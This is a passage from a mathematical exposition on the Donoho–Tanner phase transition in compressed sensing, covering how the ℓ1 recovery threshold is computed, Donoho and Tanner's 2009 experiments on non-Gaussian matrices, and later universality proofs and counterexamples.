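D is easier to compute from the polar cone than by finding the nearest point of the descent cone for every z. The polar cone consists of all vectors at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every vector in the descent cone of x. The squared length of the point in the descent cone nearest to z equals the squared distance from z to the polar cone. A vector u belongs to the polar cone if, for some number τ ≥ 0, uᵢ = τsᵢ wherever xᵢ is nonzero and |uᵢ| ≤ τ wherever xᵢ is zero.

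For a fixed τ, the distance splits into separate contributions from the entries. A nonzero entry of x contributes (zᵢ − τsᵢ)², which is 1 + τ² on average. A zero entry contributes nothing if |zᵢ| is below τ, and the square of the excess otherwise. Let φ and Φ be the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let

g(τ) = φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ),

which is the average amount by which a normal variable exceeds τ, counting zero when it does not. The average squared excess is Φ(−τ) − τg(τ), and a zero entry contributes twice this because zᵢ can exceed τ in either direction. The total is

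J(τ) = k(1 + τ²) + 2(N − k)(Φ(−τ) − τg(τ)).

The smallest value of J is an upper bound for D. It can be slightly larger than D because it uses one τ for all z, while D uses the best τ for each z. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the difference is at most 2√(N/k), which is negligible compared with N.

The derivative of the average squared excess is −2g(τ), so J is smallest where kτ = 2(N − k)g(τ). Substituting this into J and simplifying gives the curve in terms of τ:

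ρ = g(τ)/φ(τ), with δ = 2φ(τ)/(τ + 2g(τ)) for entries of either sign.

For nonnegative entries, zᵢ can exceed τ in only one direction, so the factor 2 disappears:

ρ = g(τ)/φ(τ), with δ = φ(τ)/(τ + g(τ)).

Each τ gives one point on each curve. For τ = 0.877, a normal table gives φ = 0.2716 and Φ(−τ) = 0.1902. Then g = 0.1047, and the formula for entries of either sign gives δ = 0.500 and ρ = 0.386. As τ grows, δ and ρ fall towards zero. For large τ, ρ is close to 1/τ² and τ² is roughly 2 log(1/δ), so ρ is roughly 1/(2 log(1/δ)), which agrees with the approximation for few measurements.

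In statistics, τ is also the threshold in soft thresholding, a method for removing noise. It moves each noisy entry towards zero by τ and sets entries smaller than τ in magnitude to zero. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, obtained the same curve by studying how to remove noise from a sparse vector when every entry is observed directly. If the noise has variance 1, soft thresholding gives a very large entry an average squared error of 1 + τ², and a zero entry an error of twice the average squared excess. The worst-case error per entry is therefore J(τ)/N. At the best τ, this error equals the undersampling ratio δ at which recovery begins to succeed. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2011), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, extended this rule to other kinds of structure and ways of removing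 noise.

### The curve in numbers

The following values of ρ are arithmetic from the two formulas, rounded to three decimals:

| δ = m/N | ρ, entries of either sign | ρ, nonnegative entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.189 | 0.241 |
| 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.558 |
| 0.9 | 0.678 | 0.903 |

Face counting gives values about 0.001 lower for entries of either sign, with 0.188 at δ = 0.1 and 0.385 at δ = 0.5. A table by Donoho, Maleki and Montanari supports the higher values. They ran experiments at set fractions of the threshold and listed 0.180 as 95 percent of the threshold at δ = 0.1, which implies a threshold of 0.189.

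The value of ρ is 0.189 at δ = 0.1 for entries of either sign, and at δ = 0.05 for nonnegative entries. This follows from the factor 2 in J, because a zero entry adds half as much to J when its sign is known. With the same k and m, the nonnegative problem can therefore have twice as many zero entries.

### The threshold for 10,000 features

For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the formulas give a threshold of about 354 measurements for entries of either sign and about 307 for nonnegative entries. For entries of either sign, the best τ is 2.16, so each of the 50 nonzero entries adds 1 + τ² = 5.7 measurements, or 284 in total. Each of the 9,950 zero entries adds only 0.007, or 70 in total. For nonnegative entries, the best τ is 1.95, and the nonzero entries add 240 measurements and the zero entries 67.

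The scaling law k log(N/k) gives about 265 measurements, which is 25 percent below the threshold for entries of either sign and 14 percent below the one for nonnegative entries. Matching these thresholds would require multiplying it by 1.34 and 1.16, respectively. The factor also changes with sparsity. For entries of either sign, it rises to 1.59 at k = 2,000, where the threshold is about 5,110 measurements.

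The proven guarantees at this size are much looser than the threshold. For entries of either sign, the simple theorem with √N guarantees 99 percent success only with about 1,050 or more measurements. The sharper version guarantees 99 percent success with 511 or more and 99 percent failure with 169 or fewer, allowing for the possible error in D. These bounds must hold for every convex cone, so they give little information about the actual width for this one.

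In the toy model, the number of active features has a standard deviation of about 7. Each additional active feature raises the threshold by 4.8 measurements if the method uses nonnegativity, so a change of one standard deviation moves the threshold by about 34 measurements, compared with a √D of about 18. The transition for ℓ1 minimization on the toy model's inputs would therefore be wider than for vectors with exactly 50 nonzero entries.

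### Signs matter, sizes do not

The sizes of the nonzero entries don't affect whether exact recovery succeeds. Counting faces showed this, and the descent cone confirms it, because its condition includes the entries' signs sᵢ but not their sizes. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) reports the same for a fast iterative algorithm, whose predicted and observed thresholds were both insensitive to how the sizes were distributed.

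The threshold falls from 354 to 307 measurements only if the method requires the entries to be nonnegative. Without that constraint, ℓ1 minimization needs 354 measurements even if every nonzero entry is positive, because reversing the sign of a column does not change the distribution of a Gaussian matrix.

The sizes of the nonzero entries matter when the measurements are noisy, because noise can hide a small entry. Exact recovery is then impossible, so Donoho, Maleki and Montanari studied the squared error of a version of ℓ1 minimization that allows small misfits to the measurements. They calculated the largest ratio of this error to the variance of the noise. At δ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.9 at half the threshold, 7.5 at 90 percent and 15.8 at 95 percent, and it becomes infinite at the threshold. The nonzero entries that come close to this worst case also grow without limit near the threshold.

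Donoho and colleagues tested these predictions on random problems, using nonzero entries of nearly the worst size. At δ = 0.5 and 95 percent of the threshold, the predicted ratio for such entries was 12.4, and the average over 200 trials was 11.6 for N = 1,500. With fewer measurements, agreement required much larger problems. At δ = 0.1 and the same fraction of the threshold, the predicted ratio was 2.06, while the measured ratio was 1.26 for N = 1,500, 1.59 for N = 4,000 and 1.88 for N = 8,000.

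## The 2009 experiment on non-Gaussian matrices

Both derivations of the Donoho–Tanner curve rely on a null space that is equally likely to point in any direction. Gaussian matrices have this property, but the matrices of most measuring devices do not. For example, a magnetic resonance scanner measures Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the different wave frequencies in an image, so its matrix consists of rows from a fixed table of sines and cosines. The Gaussian theory gives no threshold for such a matrix.

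Even so, experiments kept producing the same curve. *Precise Undersampling Theorems* (Donoho and Tanner, 2010) gives an example in which a vector with N = 1,600 entries, 128 of them nonzero, is measured at 481 randomly chosen Fourier frequencies. Here ρ is 0.266, a little below the threshold of 0.291. ℓ1 minimization recovered the vector in about 95.5 percent of trials, and with a Gaussian matrix of the same size it would succeed in about 93 percent.

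The curve also appeared in a problem from statistics. Suppose we fit a linear model with N/2 unknown coefficients to N observations by minimizing the sum of absolute errors, and a few of the observations are wildly wrong. Removing what the model can explain leaves m = N/2 linear measurements of the sparse vector of errors. If the Gaussian curve applies, the fit should tolerate errors in up to 0.5 × 0.386, or 19 percent, of the observations. Donoho and Tanner tested such fits on designs taken from a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows. The fits broke down where the curve predicted, even though the designs were not Gaussian.

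### A threshold that stays in place

Based on these observations, Donoho and Tanner hypothesized in 2009 that if A comes from a "well-behaved" probability distribution and x is a random k-sparse vector, the success rates of ℓ1 minimization should match those proven for large Gaussian matrices. They expected this to hold with or without the constraint that the entries of x are nonnegative. They could not say which distributions are well-behaved, but one that makes every entry of A equal to 1 clearly is not, because all m measurements then give the same number.

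Donoho and Tanner called this property universality, a term physicists use for something weaker. In percolation, each link of a grid is open with probability q, and an endless connected cluster appears once q exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 on a square grid and about 0.347 on a triangular one. On both grids, the share of points in the endless cluster grows just above the threshold as the 5/36 power of the distance from it. Physicists call this universality because the form of the transition stays the same, even though its location may change. Donoho and Tanner claimed that the location itself stays the same, and suggested "rigidity" as another name for this.

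Under the strict form of the hypothesis, a non-Gaussian matrix has exactly the same probability of success as a Gaussian one for every k, m and N. The weak form allows differences at finite sizes, provided they vanish as N grows.

The strict form fails in very small problems. With N = 3 and one measurement, a Gaussian matrix allows recovery of a vector with one nonzero entry a third of the time. If the matrix's three entries are all 1 or −1, a nonzero value in any of the vector's three positions could have produced the measurement with the same ℓ1 norm, so ℓ1 minimization has no unique solution and never succeeds. Donoho and Tanner also doubted the strict form because of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent numbers approach a normal distribution. For sums of n numbers, the difference from a normal distribution typically shrinks like 1/n if the numbers have a symmetric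 distribution and like 1/√n if they do not. They expected the differences between Gaussian and non-Gaussian matrices to shrink in a similar way.

### Nearly three million optimizations

The experiment compared Gaussian matrices with eight other ensembles, three of which were ternary:

| Ensemble | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Independent entries, 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| Rademacher | Independent entries, 1 or −1 with equal probability |
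| Ternary | Independent entries −1, 0 or 1; one third, three fifths or nine tenths of them zero on average |
| Fourier | Random rows of an N × N table of cosines |
| Hadamard | Random rows of an N × N Hadamard matrix |
| Expander | Distinct columns, each with ones in 1/15 of its positions and zeros elsewhere |

Donoho and Tanner's list describes the Rademacher entries as 0 or 1, the same as the Bernoulli entries. This is probably a mistake, since Rademacher entries are normally 1 or −1.

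Donoho and Tanner tested each ensemble on nonnegative vectors, with nonzero entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and on signed vectors, with nonzero entries between −1 and 1. They placed the nonzero entries at random. They used N = 200, 400 and 1,600 for most ensembles, and 256 and 512 for the Hadamard runs. At N = 1,600, m took nine evenly spaced values from 160 to 1,440. For each m, they chose values of k for which the success rate ranged from 5 to 95 percent. They counted a recovery as a success if the solution agreed with the true vector to six digits.

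They reported 2,948,000 optimizations in 16,984 situations, which took 6.8 years of processor time on up to 200 processors. The number of optimizations equals 200 problems in each of the 14,740 situations used in the main statistical fits, so it seems to leave out the Gaussian baseline and the two ensembles they analysed later, Hadamard and Rademacher.

In each situation, they compared the success rate in 200 non-Gaussian problems with the rate in 1,000 Gaussian problems of the same size and sparsity. The Z-score is the Gaussian rate minus the non-Gaussian rate, divided by the standard error of this difference. If the true rates are equal, Z-scores approximately follow a standard normal distribution, and about 95 percent lie between −2 and 2. Near a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so a single comparison can reliably detect only differences of about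 8 points or more. Detecting smaller differences requires many comparisons that differ in the same direction.

To check the method, Donoho and Tanner compared Gaussian matrices with newly drawn Gaussian matrices. They found that 170 of 180 Z-scores for nonnegative vectors and 175 of 181 for signed vectors were between −2 and 2. When they compared nonnegative recovery with signed recovery, which has a different threshold, the Z-scores were far from zero.

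### Where the Gaussian transition lies at finite size

The Gaussian runs also measured how closely problems of moderate size follow the limiting curve. Donoho and Tanner recorded the value of ρ at which half the recoveries succeed, and the width w of the transition. They defined w so that success falls from 90 to 10 percent over a distance of 2.56w in ρ. If the success rate follows a normal distribution function, w is its standard deviation. The results for signed vectors, for six values of δ between 0.2 and 0.8, were:

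| N | 50 percent point minus theoretical ρ | √N · w |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0043 to 0.0114 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.0020 to 0.0048 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| 1,600 | 0.0008 to 0.0018 | 0.62 to 0.68 |

The width is therefore close to 0.65/√N, or 0.016 at N = 1,600. With 800 measurements of 1,600 entries, the success rate falls from 90 to 10 percent as k increases by about 33 around the threshold of 308. With k fixed instead, the same fall takes a decrease of about 50 measurements. The simple theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues, which covers every convex cone, allows the fall to span up to about 430 measurements.

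The distance between the 50 percent point and the curve shrinks roughly like 1/N, much faster than the width does. The small distance that remains at N = 1,600 is partly due to the theoretical values, which come from face counting and are slightly low. If we compute the curve from the formula in τ instead, all six 50 percent points at N = 1,600 are within 0.001 of it.

A normal distribution function described the fall in the success rate well, except that it approached zero too quickly for the densest vectors. A logistic function fitted nearly as well.

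### How the other matrices compared

At N = 1,600, the 50 percent curves of the non-Gaussian ensembles looked the same as the Gaussian curve, for both nonnegative and signed vectors. So did the Hadamard curve, measured at N = 512. Most Z-scores across the experiment were between −2 and 2, as would be expected if the success rates were equal.

Within each ensemble, however, the Z-scores changed systematically with δ. Donoho and Tanner fitted their mean with

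mean Z = (α + β(δ − 1/2)) / √N,

with separate values of α and β for each ensemble and type of vector. For Fourier matrices and nonnegative vectors, the fit gives α = 1.6 and β = 71. At N = 200, the mean Z-score is then about 2.1 at δ = 0.9 and −1.9 at δ = 0.1. Near the threshold, this means that the Gaussian matrix succeeds about 8 percentage points more often at δ = 0.9 and about 7 points less often at δ = 0.1. Chance could not explain trends of this size over thousands of comparisons, so Donoho and Tanner rejected the strict form of universality.

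The same trends support the weak form because they shrink as N grows. At N = 1,600, the Fourier differences are only about 3 percentage points. To test whether some difference might remain for arbitrarily large problems, Donoho and Tanner then added terms to the model that do not shrink with N. These terms did not significantly improve the fit to 9,996 Z-scores from the Bernoulli, Fourier and two denser ternary ensembles (p = 0.75).

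The rate at which the differences shrink is less certain. Of the seven exponents tried, 1/2 fit best, explaining about 98 percent of the variation in the fitted coefficients, but 1/4 explained about 95 percent. It is hard to tell such rates apart with only three problem sizes.

Donoho and Tanner had also used the same data to choose the exponent and to test the model. The Rademacher results arrived after the rest of the analysis, so they provided an independent check. The model fitted these results well with the exponent already fixed, and again the terms that do not shrink did not contribute significantly.

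### Why sparse matrices did badly in small problems

Three ensembles fitted poorly at small N and small δ: the ternary matrices with nine tenths zeros, the expander matrices and the Hadamard matrices. Some of their Z-scores were as high as 20. For the ternary and expander matrices, the number of nonzero entries at which about half the recoveries succeeded was:

| N | m | Vectors | Gaussian | Sparse ternary | Expander |
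|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | nonnegative | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | signed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 60 | nonnegative | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| 200 | 60 | signed | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| 1,600 | 160 | nonnegative | 39 | 38 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 160 | signed | 30 | 29 | 31 |

The problems with 20 and 160 measurements both have δ = 0.1, so they differ only in size. The large gap at N = 200 has almost disappeared at N = 1,600.

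The ternary matrices show why. With 20 measurements, a column is all zeros with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so about 24 of the 200 columns are empty. An entry that belongs to an empty column affects no measurement, so no method can recover it if it is nonzero. With 160 measurements, only about one matrix in 13,000 has an empty column, even with 1,600 columns.

Empty columns are an extreme case of columns that are not in general position. Expander matrices with 20 to 40 measurements of 200 entries also had small linearly dependent sets, some with only six columns. For N = 1,600 and m = 160, a search for unusually small dependent sets found none in either ensemble.

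Donoho and Tanner could account for most of the misfit at N = 200 by lowering the 50 percent point of the sparse ternary matrices by one transition width, about 0.046 in ρ. The same rule, fixed before the Hadamard data were available, described the Hadamard misfit at N = 256 reasonably well. Most of that misfit had disappeared by N = 512, but two sizes are too few to establish how fast it shrinks with N.

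The evidence for weak universality is less clear for the sparse matrices than for the others. Their Z-scores varied more than the fitted model could explain, and a few of the terms that do not shrink with N were statistically significant. Donoho and Tanner attributed the significant terms to the model's poor fit. The agreement at N = 1,600 supports this reading, although the sparse ternary matrices still showed small deviations at low δ.

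### How far the evidence reaches

This experiment is a strong test of the hypothesis, though no experiment at finite sizes can prove a statement about the limit of large N. Suppose the threshold of some ensemble differed from the Gaussian one by a fixed 0.003 in ρ. Because the transition narrows as N grows, the difference in success rates near the threshold would grow from about 3 percentage points at N = 200 to 7 at N = 1,600 and 18 at N = 10,000. The observed differences shrank instead. An average difference of order 1/√N in success rates, combined with a transition width of the same order, implies that the threshold moves by only about 1/N. The experiment could still have missed a much smaller fixed gap.

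The experiment tested only the weak threshold, because it used randomly chosen vectors. A matrix that fails on a tiny share of sparse vectors could still succeed in all 200 trials, so the results do not show whether the strong threshold is also universal. They also apply only to ℓ1 minimization, since other recovery methods have transitions in different places.

The choice of matrices was limited too. Some ensembles had dependent rows or columns, but Donoho and Tanner saw "a certain air of 'orthogonality' or 'weak independence'" in all of them. They also drew each matrix without regard to the vectors to be recovered, whereas training fits the matrix W of a toy model to its features. The agreement cannot extend to every matrix, because a matrix with columns from the moment curve guarantees recovery of far denser nonnegative vectors than a Gaussian matrix can.

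Theory at the time could not explain the results. Adamczak and colleagues had proved that ℓ1 minimization succeeds in some region of the δ–ρ square for a range of matrices with independent columns, but not that this region ends at the Gaussian curve. Donoho and Tanner therefore posed the open problem of characterizing the class of matrix ensembles whose transitions match those of Gaussian polytopes. They noted that mathematicians took two centuries after discovering the central limit effect to describe precisely which distributions show it. Proofs that the Gaussian transition holds for a broad class of matrices with independent entries followed within a few years, but *Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (2019) still cited experiments as evidence that it holds more widely.

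## What has been proved about universality and where it fails

Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015) gave the first proof of universality in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*. They analysed an iterative algorithm that has the same threshold as ℓ1 minimization and showed that the algorithm's behaviour for large N does not depend on how the entries of A are distributed. From this they deduced that the Donoho–Tanner curve holds for many matrices with independent entries.

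### Approximate message passing

The method, approximate message passing, is the fast iterative algorithm whose threshold was insensitive to the sizes of the nonzero entries. Scale A so that its entries have variance 1/m, which gives its columns a length of about 1. The algorithm starts from x⁰ = 0 and repeats two steps:

zᵗ = y − Axᵗ + bₜzᵗ⁻¹

xᵗ⁺¹ = η(xᵗ + Aᵀzᵗ; τσₜ)

The first step computes the part of the measurements that the current estimate does not explain and adds a correction. For large N, bₜ is the number of nonzero entries in xᵗ divided by m. In the second step, η is soft thresholding with threshold τσₜ.

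In the first round, η acts on AᵀAx. Entry i of this vector is roughly xᵢ plus the overlaps of column i with the columns of the other nonzero entries. These overlaps are many small random contributions, so their sum is close to normally distributed. The algorithm therefore has to remove normal noise from a sparse vector. State evolution is the statement that this remains true in every later round, with a noise variance that follows

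σ²ₜ₊₁ = (1/δ) · E[(η(X + σₜZ; τσₜ) − X)²].

Here X is a randomly chosen entry of x, and Z is a standard normal variable.

Once the noise is small compared with the nonzero entries, the average squared error per entry is σₜ²J(τ)/N, where J is the function whose smallest value gives the ℓ1 threshold. Each round then multiplies the noise variance by J(τ)/m, so the noise shrinks to zero if m is larger than J(τ). For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the smallest value of J is 354. With 500 measurements, each round eventually removes about 29 percent of the variance, but with 300 the variance settles at a positive value and the algorithm never reaches x.

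The correction bₜzᵗ⁻¹ is essential. To explain it, Bayati and colleagues use a symmetric N × N matrix A with entries of variance 1/N and zeros on the diagonal. If we multiply the all-ones vector by A twice, the first entry of the result is the sum of A₁ᵢAᵢⱼ over all i and j. The terms with j = 1 are squares that add up to about 1, while the rest average to zero. The entry therefore includes a contribution from its own starting value, so the noise no longer averages to zero. Subtracting the starting vector removes this contribution, and the correction term does the same in the general algorithm.

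### Why only two moments matter

The soft thresholding function η has corners, so Bayati and colleagues approximate it by polynomials. Each entry of the estimate is then a polynomial in the entries of A, so they can expand powers of the estimate into products of matrix entries and average each product.

A product in which some matrix entry occurs only once averages to zero, because the entries have mean zero. If every entry in a product occurs exactly twice, the product's average depends only on the variances. If an entry occurs three or more times, the average also depends on the rest of the distribution, but there are too few such products to matter when N is large.

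The simplest case is a sum of N independent entries, each with variance 1/N. The average fourth power of the sum is 3 + (κ − 3)/N, where κ is the average fourth power of an entry scaled to variance 1. κ is 3 for normal entries and 1 for entries of ±1, so with N = 10,000 the two averages are 3 and 2.9998. For any fixed number of rounds, Bayati and colleagues bound such differences by a constant times 1/√N.

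### From the algorithm to ℓ1 minimization

For the case above the threshold, Bayati and colleagues use the algorithm to construct a vector that fits the measurements and has a smaller sum of absolute values than x, so ℓ1 minimization does not recover x.

Below the threshold, the proof uses zᵗ to construct the vector λ from the geometric argument, whose inner products with the columns are ±1 at the nonzero positions and smaller in magnitude elsewhere. After finitely many rounds, λ meets these conditions only approximately. To rule out other solutions, the proof therefore also needs the columns whose inner products with λ are close to ±1 to be far from linearly dependent.

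Their theorem has three conditions:

- The entries of A are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. They don't need to have the same distribution.
- The entries are sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large values are about as rare as for a normal variable.
- Each entry is the sum of an arbitrary part and an independent normal part, whose share of the variance does not shrink as N grows.

The normal part can be arbitrarily small, but the condition still excludes matrices of ±1 entries. Bayati and colleagues need the condition only below the threshold, to keep the columns far from linearly dependent, and they regard it as an artifact of their proof.

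### Replacing the entries one at a time

Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, removed the normal part and allowed entries with heavier tails. The entries must be independent and symmetrically distributed, with mean zero, variance one, and a common bound on the average of |Aᵢⱼ|ᵖ for some p above 4. These conditions cover matrices of ±1 entries, matrices with a fixed share of zeros, and matrices whose entries follow a Student t distribution with more than four degrees of freedom.

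Oymak and Tropp's proof uses the descent cone of x. ℓ1 minimization succeeds if the minimum of ‖Av‖ over unit vectors v in this cone is positive. This minimum was already known for Gaussian matrices. Oymak and Tropp extend the result to other matrices with a technique that Lindeberg used for the central limit theorem in 1922. They replace the entries of A with normal ones, one at a time, and track how much the minimum changes. An entry and its replacement have the same mean and variance, so the first two terms of a Taylor expansion agree and only the small higher terms contribute to the change.

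This works badly for vectors v with a few large entries, because the corresponding columns of A have too much influence on Av. Oymak and Tropp therefore divide the cone into pieces according to which few entries may be large. In each piece, they replace only the columns for the other entries, then show that the columns they kept hardly matter. To prove failure below the threshold, they apply a similar argument to the polar cone.

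The theorem covers four of the eight non-Gaussian ensembles from the 2009 experiment, namely the Rademacher matrices and the three ternary ones. It leaves out Bernoulli matrices because entries of 0 and 1 do not have mean zero. This obstacle is minor, because subtracting the average measurement from every measurement removes the effect of the nonzero mean and loses only one measurement's worth of information.

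The result also extends beyond ℓ1 minimization to recovery methods that minimize any convex function f. The threshold is then the statistical dimension of the descent cone of f for every matrix in the class, provided that this dimension grows in proportion to N. The threshold for nonnegative vectors is therefore universal too, since the constraint only makes the cone smaller. The result also covers the recovery of low-rank matrices, which have their own convex penalty.

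Oymak and Tropp leave several questions open. They prove that the transition occurs within a window that is small compared with N, whereas for Gaussian matrices the width is known to be at most of order √N. For ℓ1 minimization, they also assume that k grows in proportion to N. They say that a refined argument allows k to grow slightly more slowly, but it is unknown how sparse the vectors can become before universality fails.

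Other properties of the same matrices are not universal. One example is the largest value of ‖Av‖ over vectors v with nonnegative entries that sum to 1, which equals the length of the longest column of A. If the entries of A are ±1, every column has length √m, but if they are heavy-tailed, some columns are much longer.

Amelunxen and colleagues claimed to be the first to prove the Gaussian threshold, but Oymak and Tropp credit Bayati and colleagues with the first rigorous proof and Amelunxen and colleagues with the first complete proof by integral geometry. Tropp is also an author of the Amelunxen paper.

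### Rotationally invariant matrices

*On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (Abbara, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of universality for a class of matrices whose entries can depend on each other. Every matrix can be written as A = UΣV, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values. Suppose that V is a uniformly random rotation, independent of U and Σ, and that all m singular values are positive. Multiplying y by the inverse of U and then dividing each entry by its singular value gives the measurements that the first m rows of V would have produced. These measurements don't depend on U or Σ, so all such matrices have the same threshold. Gaussian matrices belong to this class, so that threshold is the Donoho–Tanner curve.

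The null space of A depends only on V and is equally likely to point in any direction, as it is for a Gaussian matrix. For every N, m and k, the probability of success is therefore exactly the same as for a Gaussian matrix, which is a stronger result than a common threshold. This is the strict form of universality, which Donoho and Tanner rejected for the matrices in their experiment.

The proof works only for exact measurements. If y contains noise, inverting Σ amplifies it more in some directions than in others, so the error depends on the singular values.

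Physicists had found signs of this universality earlier with the replica method. This method calculates the average of a logarithm from the averages of whole-number powers, then lets the power shrink to zero as if it could take any value. That step is not rigorous, so the results are heuristic. Abbara and colleagues note that Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka used a replica calculation in 2009 and found hints that the ℓ1 threshold is the same for all rotationally invariant matrices.

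For more structured matrices, Abbara and colleagues relied on experiments. They solved the ℓ1 problem with a relative of approximate message passing for rotationally invariant matrices, using 20 to 50 runs per setting. They tested random rows of a cosine table with N = 2,000 and of a Hadamard matrix with N = 4,096. They also tested random feature matrices, made by multiplying two Gaussian matrices and applying ReLU, the sign function or the hyperbolic tangent to each entry of the product. All the transitions matched the Donoho–Tanner curve.

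### Deterministic matrices

In 2013, Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues tested matrices with no randomness. Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022), in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, describe these matrices as incoherent tight frames. The rows are perpendicular and equal in length, and the columns are nearly perpendicular and equal in length.

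The simplest example, "spikes and sines", is an identity matrix and a Fourier matrix side by side. In an equiangular tight frame, another type tested, every pair of columns has the same overlap in absolute value. For columns of length 1, this overlap is √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))), slightly smaller than 1/√m, the typical overlap of two random columns. In the experiments, the ℓ1 thresholds of several equiangular tight frames matched those of Gaussian matrices.

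Dudeja and colleagues came close to a proof for such frames. Their class consists of matrices of the form A = JS, where J is fixed and S multiplies each column by 1 or −1 at random. J must satisfy three conditions:

- Its largest singular value stays bounded as N grows.
- The distribution of its squared singular values, including N − m zeros when m < N, approaches a fixed limit.
- For each fixed power r, every entry of (JᵀJ)ʳ differs from the corresponding entry of a multiple of the identity matrix by little more than 1/√N.

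For r = 1, the third condition requires columns of nearly equal length with small overlaps. This is the only case that needs checking for a tight frame, because all powers of JᵀJ are equal. The random signs in S are unnecessary if the entries of x are already equally likely to have either sign. J then gives the same results as JS, because reversing the sign of a column has the same effect on ℓ1 minimization as reversing the sign of the corresponding entry of x.

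Dudeja and colleagues prove that proximal gradient descent, a standard iterative method for sparse regression, behaves identically for any fixed number of steps on two matrices in the class with the same limiting distribution of singular values. *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices* (Dudeja, Lu and Sen, 2022) had earlier proved a similar result for a version of approximate message passing without memory of earlier rounds.

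The theorem does not cover ℓ1 minimization itself. To extend the result from finitely many steps to the final solution, Dudeja and colleagues need either a strongly convex penalty, which curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, or a matrix JᵀJ whose eigenvalues stay away from zero. When m < N, ℓ1 minimization meets neither condition, because the absolute value is made of straight lines and JᵀJ has at least N − m zero eigenvalues. Adding a small multiple of the sum of squared entries to the penalty satisfies the first condition, but the modified method no longer recovers x exactly. In an experiment with this modified penalty, where x had about 2.1 million entries and a tenth of them were nonzero, structured matrices and randomly rotated matrices with the same singular values produced the same errors.

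For deterministic frames under plain ℓ1 minimization, the evidence therefore remains experimental.

### Matrices with a different threshold

The entries of Donoho and Tanner's all-ones matrix have mean 1 and variance 0. Subtracting the average measurement from each measurement makes the theorems applicable to Bernoulli matrices, but it turns every entry of the all-ones matrix into zero.

Abbara and colleagues report a less obvious exception, the Haar wavelet matrices. These matrices have perpendicular rows, as Hadamard matrices do, but the researchers' algorithm did not converge on them. A likely reason is that the columns come in pairs that are equal up to sign except in a single row. If the measurements are a random sample of the rows and miss that row, no method can tell which column of the pair a nonzero entry belongs to. When half the rows are missing, the chance that 10 nonzero entries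 all avoid this problem is about one in a thousand.

The choice of rows in a Fourier matrix can also raise the threshold. With randomly chosen frequencies, the 2009 experiment found the Gaussian threshold. If the rows are instead the sines and cosines of the m/2 lowest frequencies, and the sum of the unknown vector's entries is also known, then the columns lie on a closed curve related to the moment curve. Their convex hull is a cyclic polytope, which has as many faces as possible for its dimension and number of vertices.

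As with the moment curve, these measurements determine every nonnegative vector with k ≤ m/2 nonzero entries. To see this, place the N positions at equal distances around a circle, and let s₁, …, s_k be the angles of the nonzero entries. The function

p(t) = (1 − cos(t − s₁)) · … · (1 − cos(t − s_k))

is zero at these angles and positive everywhere else, and it contains only frequencies up to k. The measurements therefore determine the sum of p(tⱼ)xⱼ over all positions, and this sum is zero. Any other nonnegative vector with the same measurements must also give zero, so it can have nonzero entries only at the same k positions. The columns there are linearly independent, so the two vectors are equal.

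With 10,000 entries and 1,000 measurements, this guarantees recovery of every nonnegative vector with up to 500 nonzero entries. A Gaussian matrix of the same size recovers almost every nonnegative vector only up to 241 nonzero entries. The guarantee exceeds the Gaussian weak threshold for all δ below about 0.43.

If the entries can have either sign, ℓ1 minimization with the same matrix can fail on a vector with only two nonzero entries. Neighbouring columns are almost equal, so a vector with 1 and −1 in neighbouring positions produces measurements close to zero. At δ = 0.1, other vectors fit these measurements with absolute values that sum to at most about 0.32, compared with 2 for the true vector, so ℓ1 minimization does not recover it. Strong correlation between columns can therefore move the threshold in either direction, depending on what we know about the signs.

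Correlation between the rows of A is harmless by comparison. Multiplying A from the left by any invertible matrix mixes its rows but leaves the null space unchanged, so ℓ1 minimization recovers exactly the same vectors.

### What the matching matrices have in common

The matrices that share the Gaussian threshold have columns of nearly equal length once we subtract the columns' common mean, which uses up only one measurement. Most pairs of columns overlap little after this subtraction, and small sets of columns are rarely linearly dependent. The sparse matrices in the 2009 experiment came close to the Gaussian threshold only at sizes where they met these conditions.

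Besides these properties, recovery requires that the positions of the vector's nonzero entries be unrelated to the matrix. The proofs meet this condition in different ways. When the entries of A are independent and identically distributed, Bayati and colleagues allow any fixed vector x, since the columns are interchangeable. When the distributions differ from entry to entry, they require random nonzero positions that are independent of A. Oymak and Tropp fix x and draw A independently of it. For a deterministic frame, all the randomness has to come from the vector.

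Universality does not extend to the strong threshold, the number of nonzero entries up to which a matrix recovers every vector. A frame of 10,000 spikes and 10,000 sines (m = 10,000, N = 20,000) is a counterexample. A row of 100 evenly spaced spikes equals a sum of 100 evenly spaced frequencies, and the two descriptions have the same sum of absolute values, so ℓ1 minimization cannot distinguish them. The frame therefore fails on some vectors with only 100 nonzero entries, while a Gaussian matrix of the same size recovers every vector with up to about 890. For randomly placed entries, the frame has the same threshold as the Gaussian matrix.

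A weaker relation between matrix and vector can also shift the threshold. In 2012, Kabashima, Vehkaperä and Chatterjee applied the replica method to matrices made of several random orthogonal blocks side by side. They found the usual threshold when the vector's nonzero entries were spread evenly over the blocks, but better recovery when some blocks had a larger share than others. Their numerical experiments agreed with the calculation.

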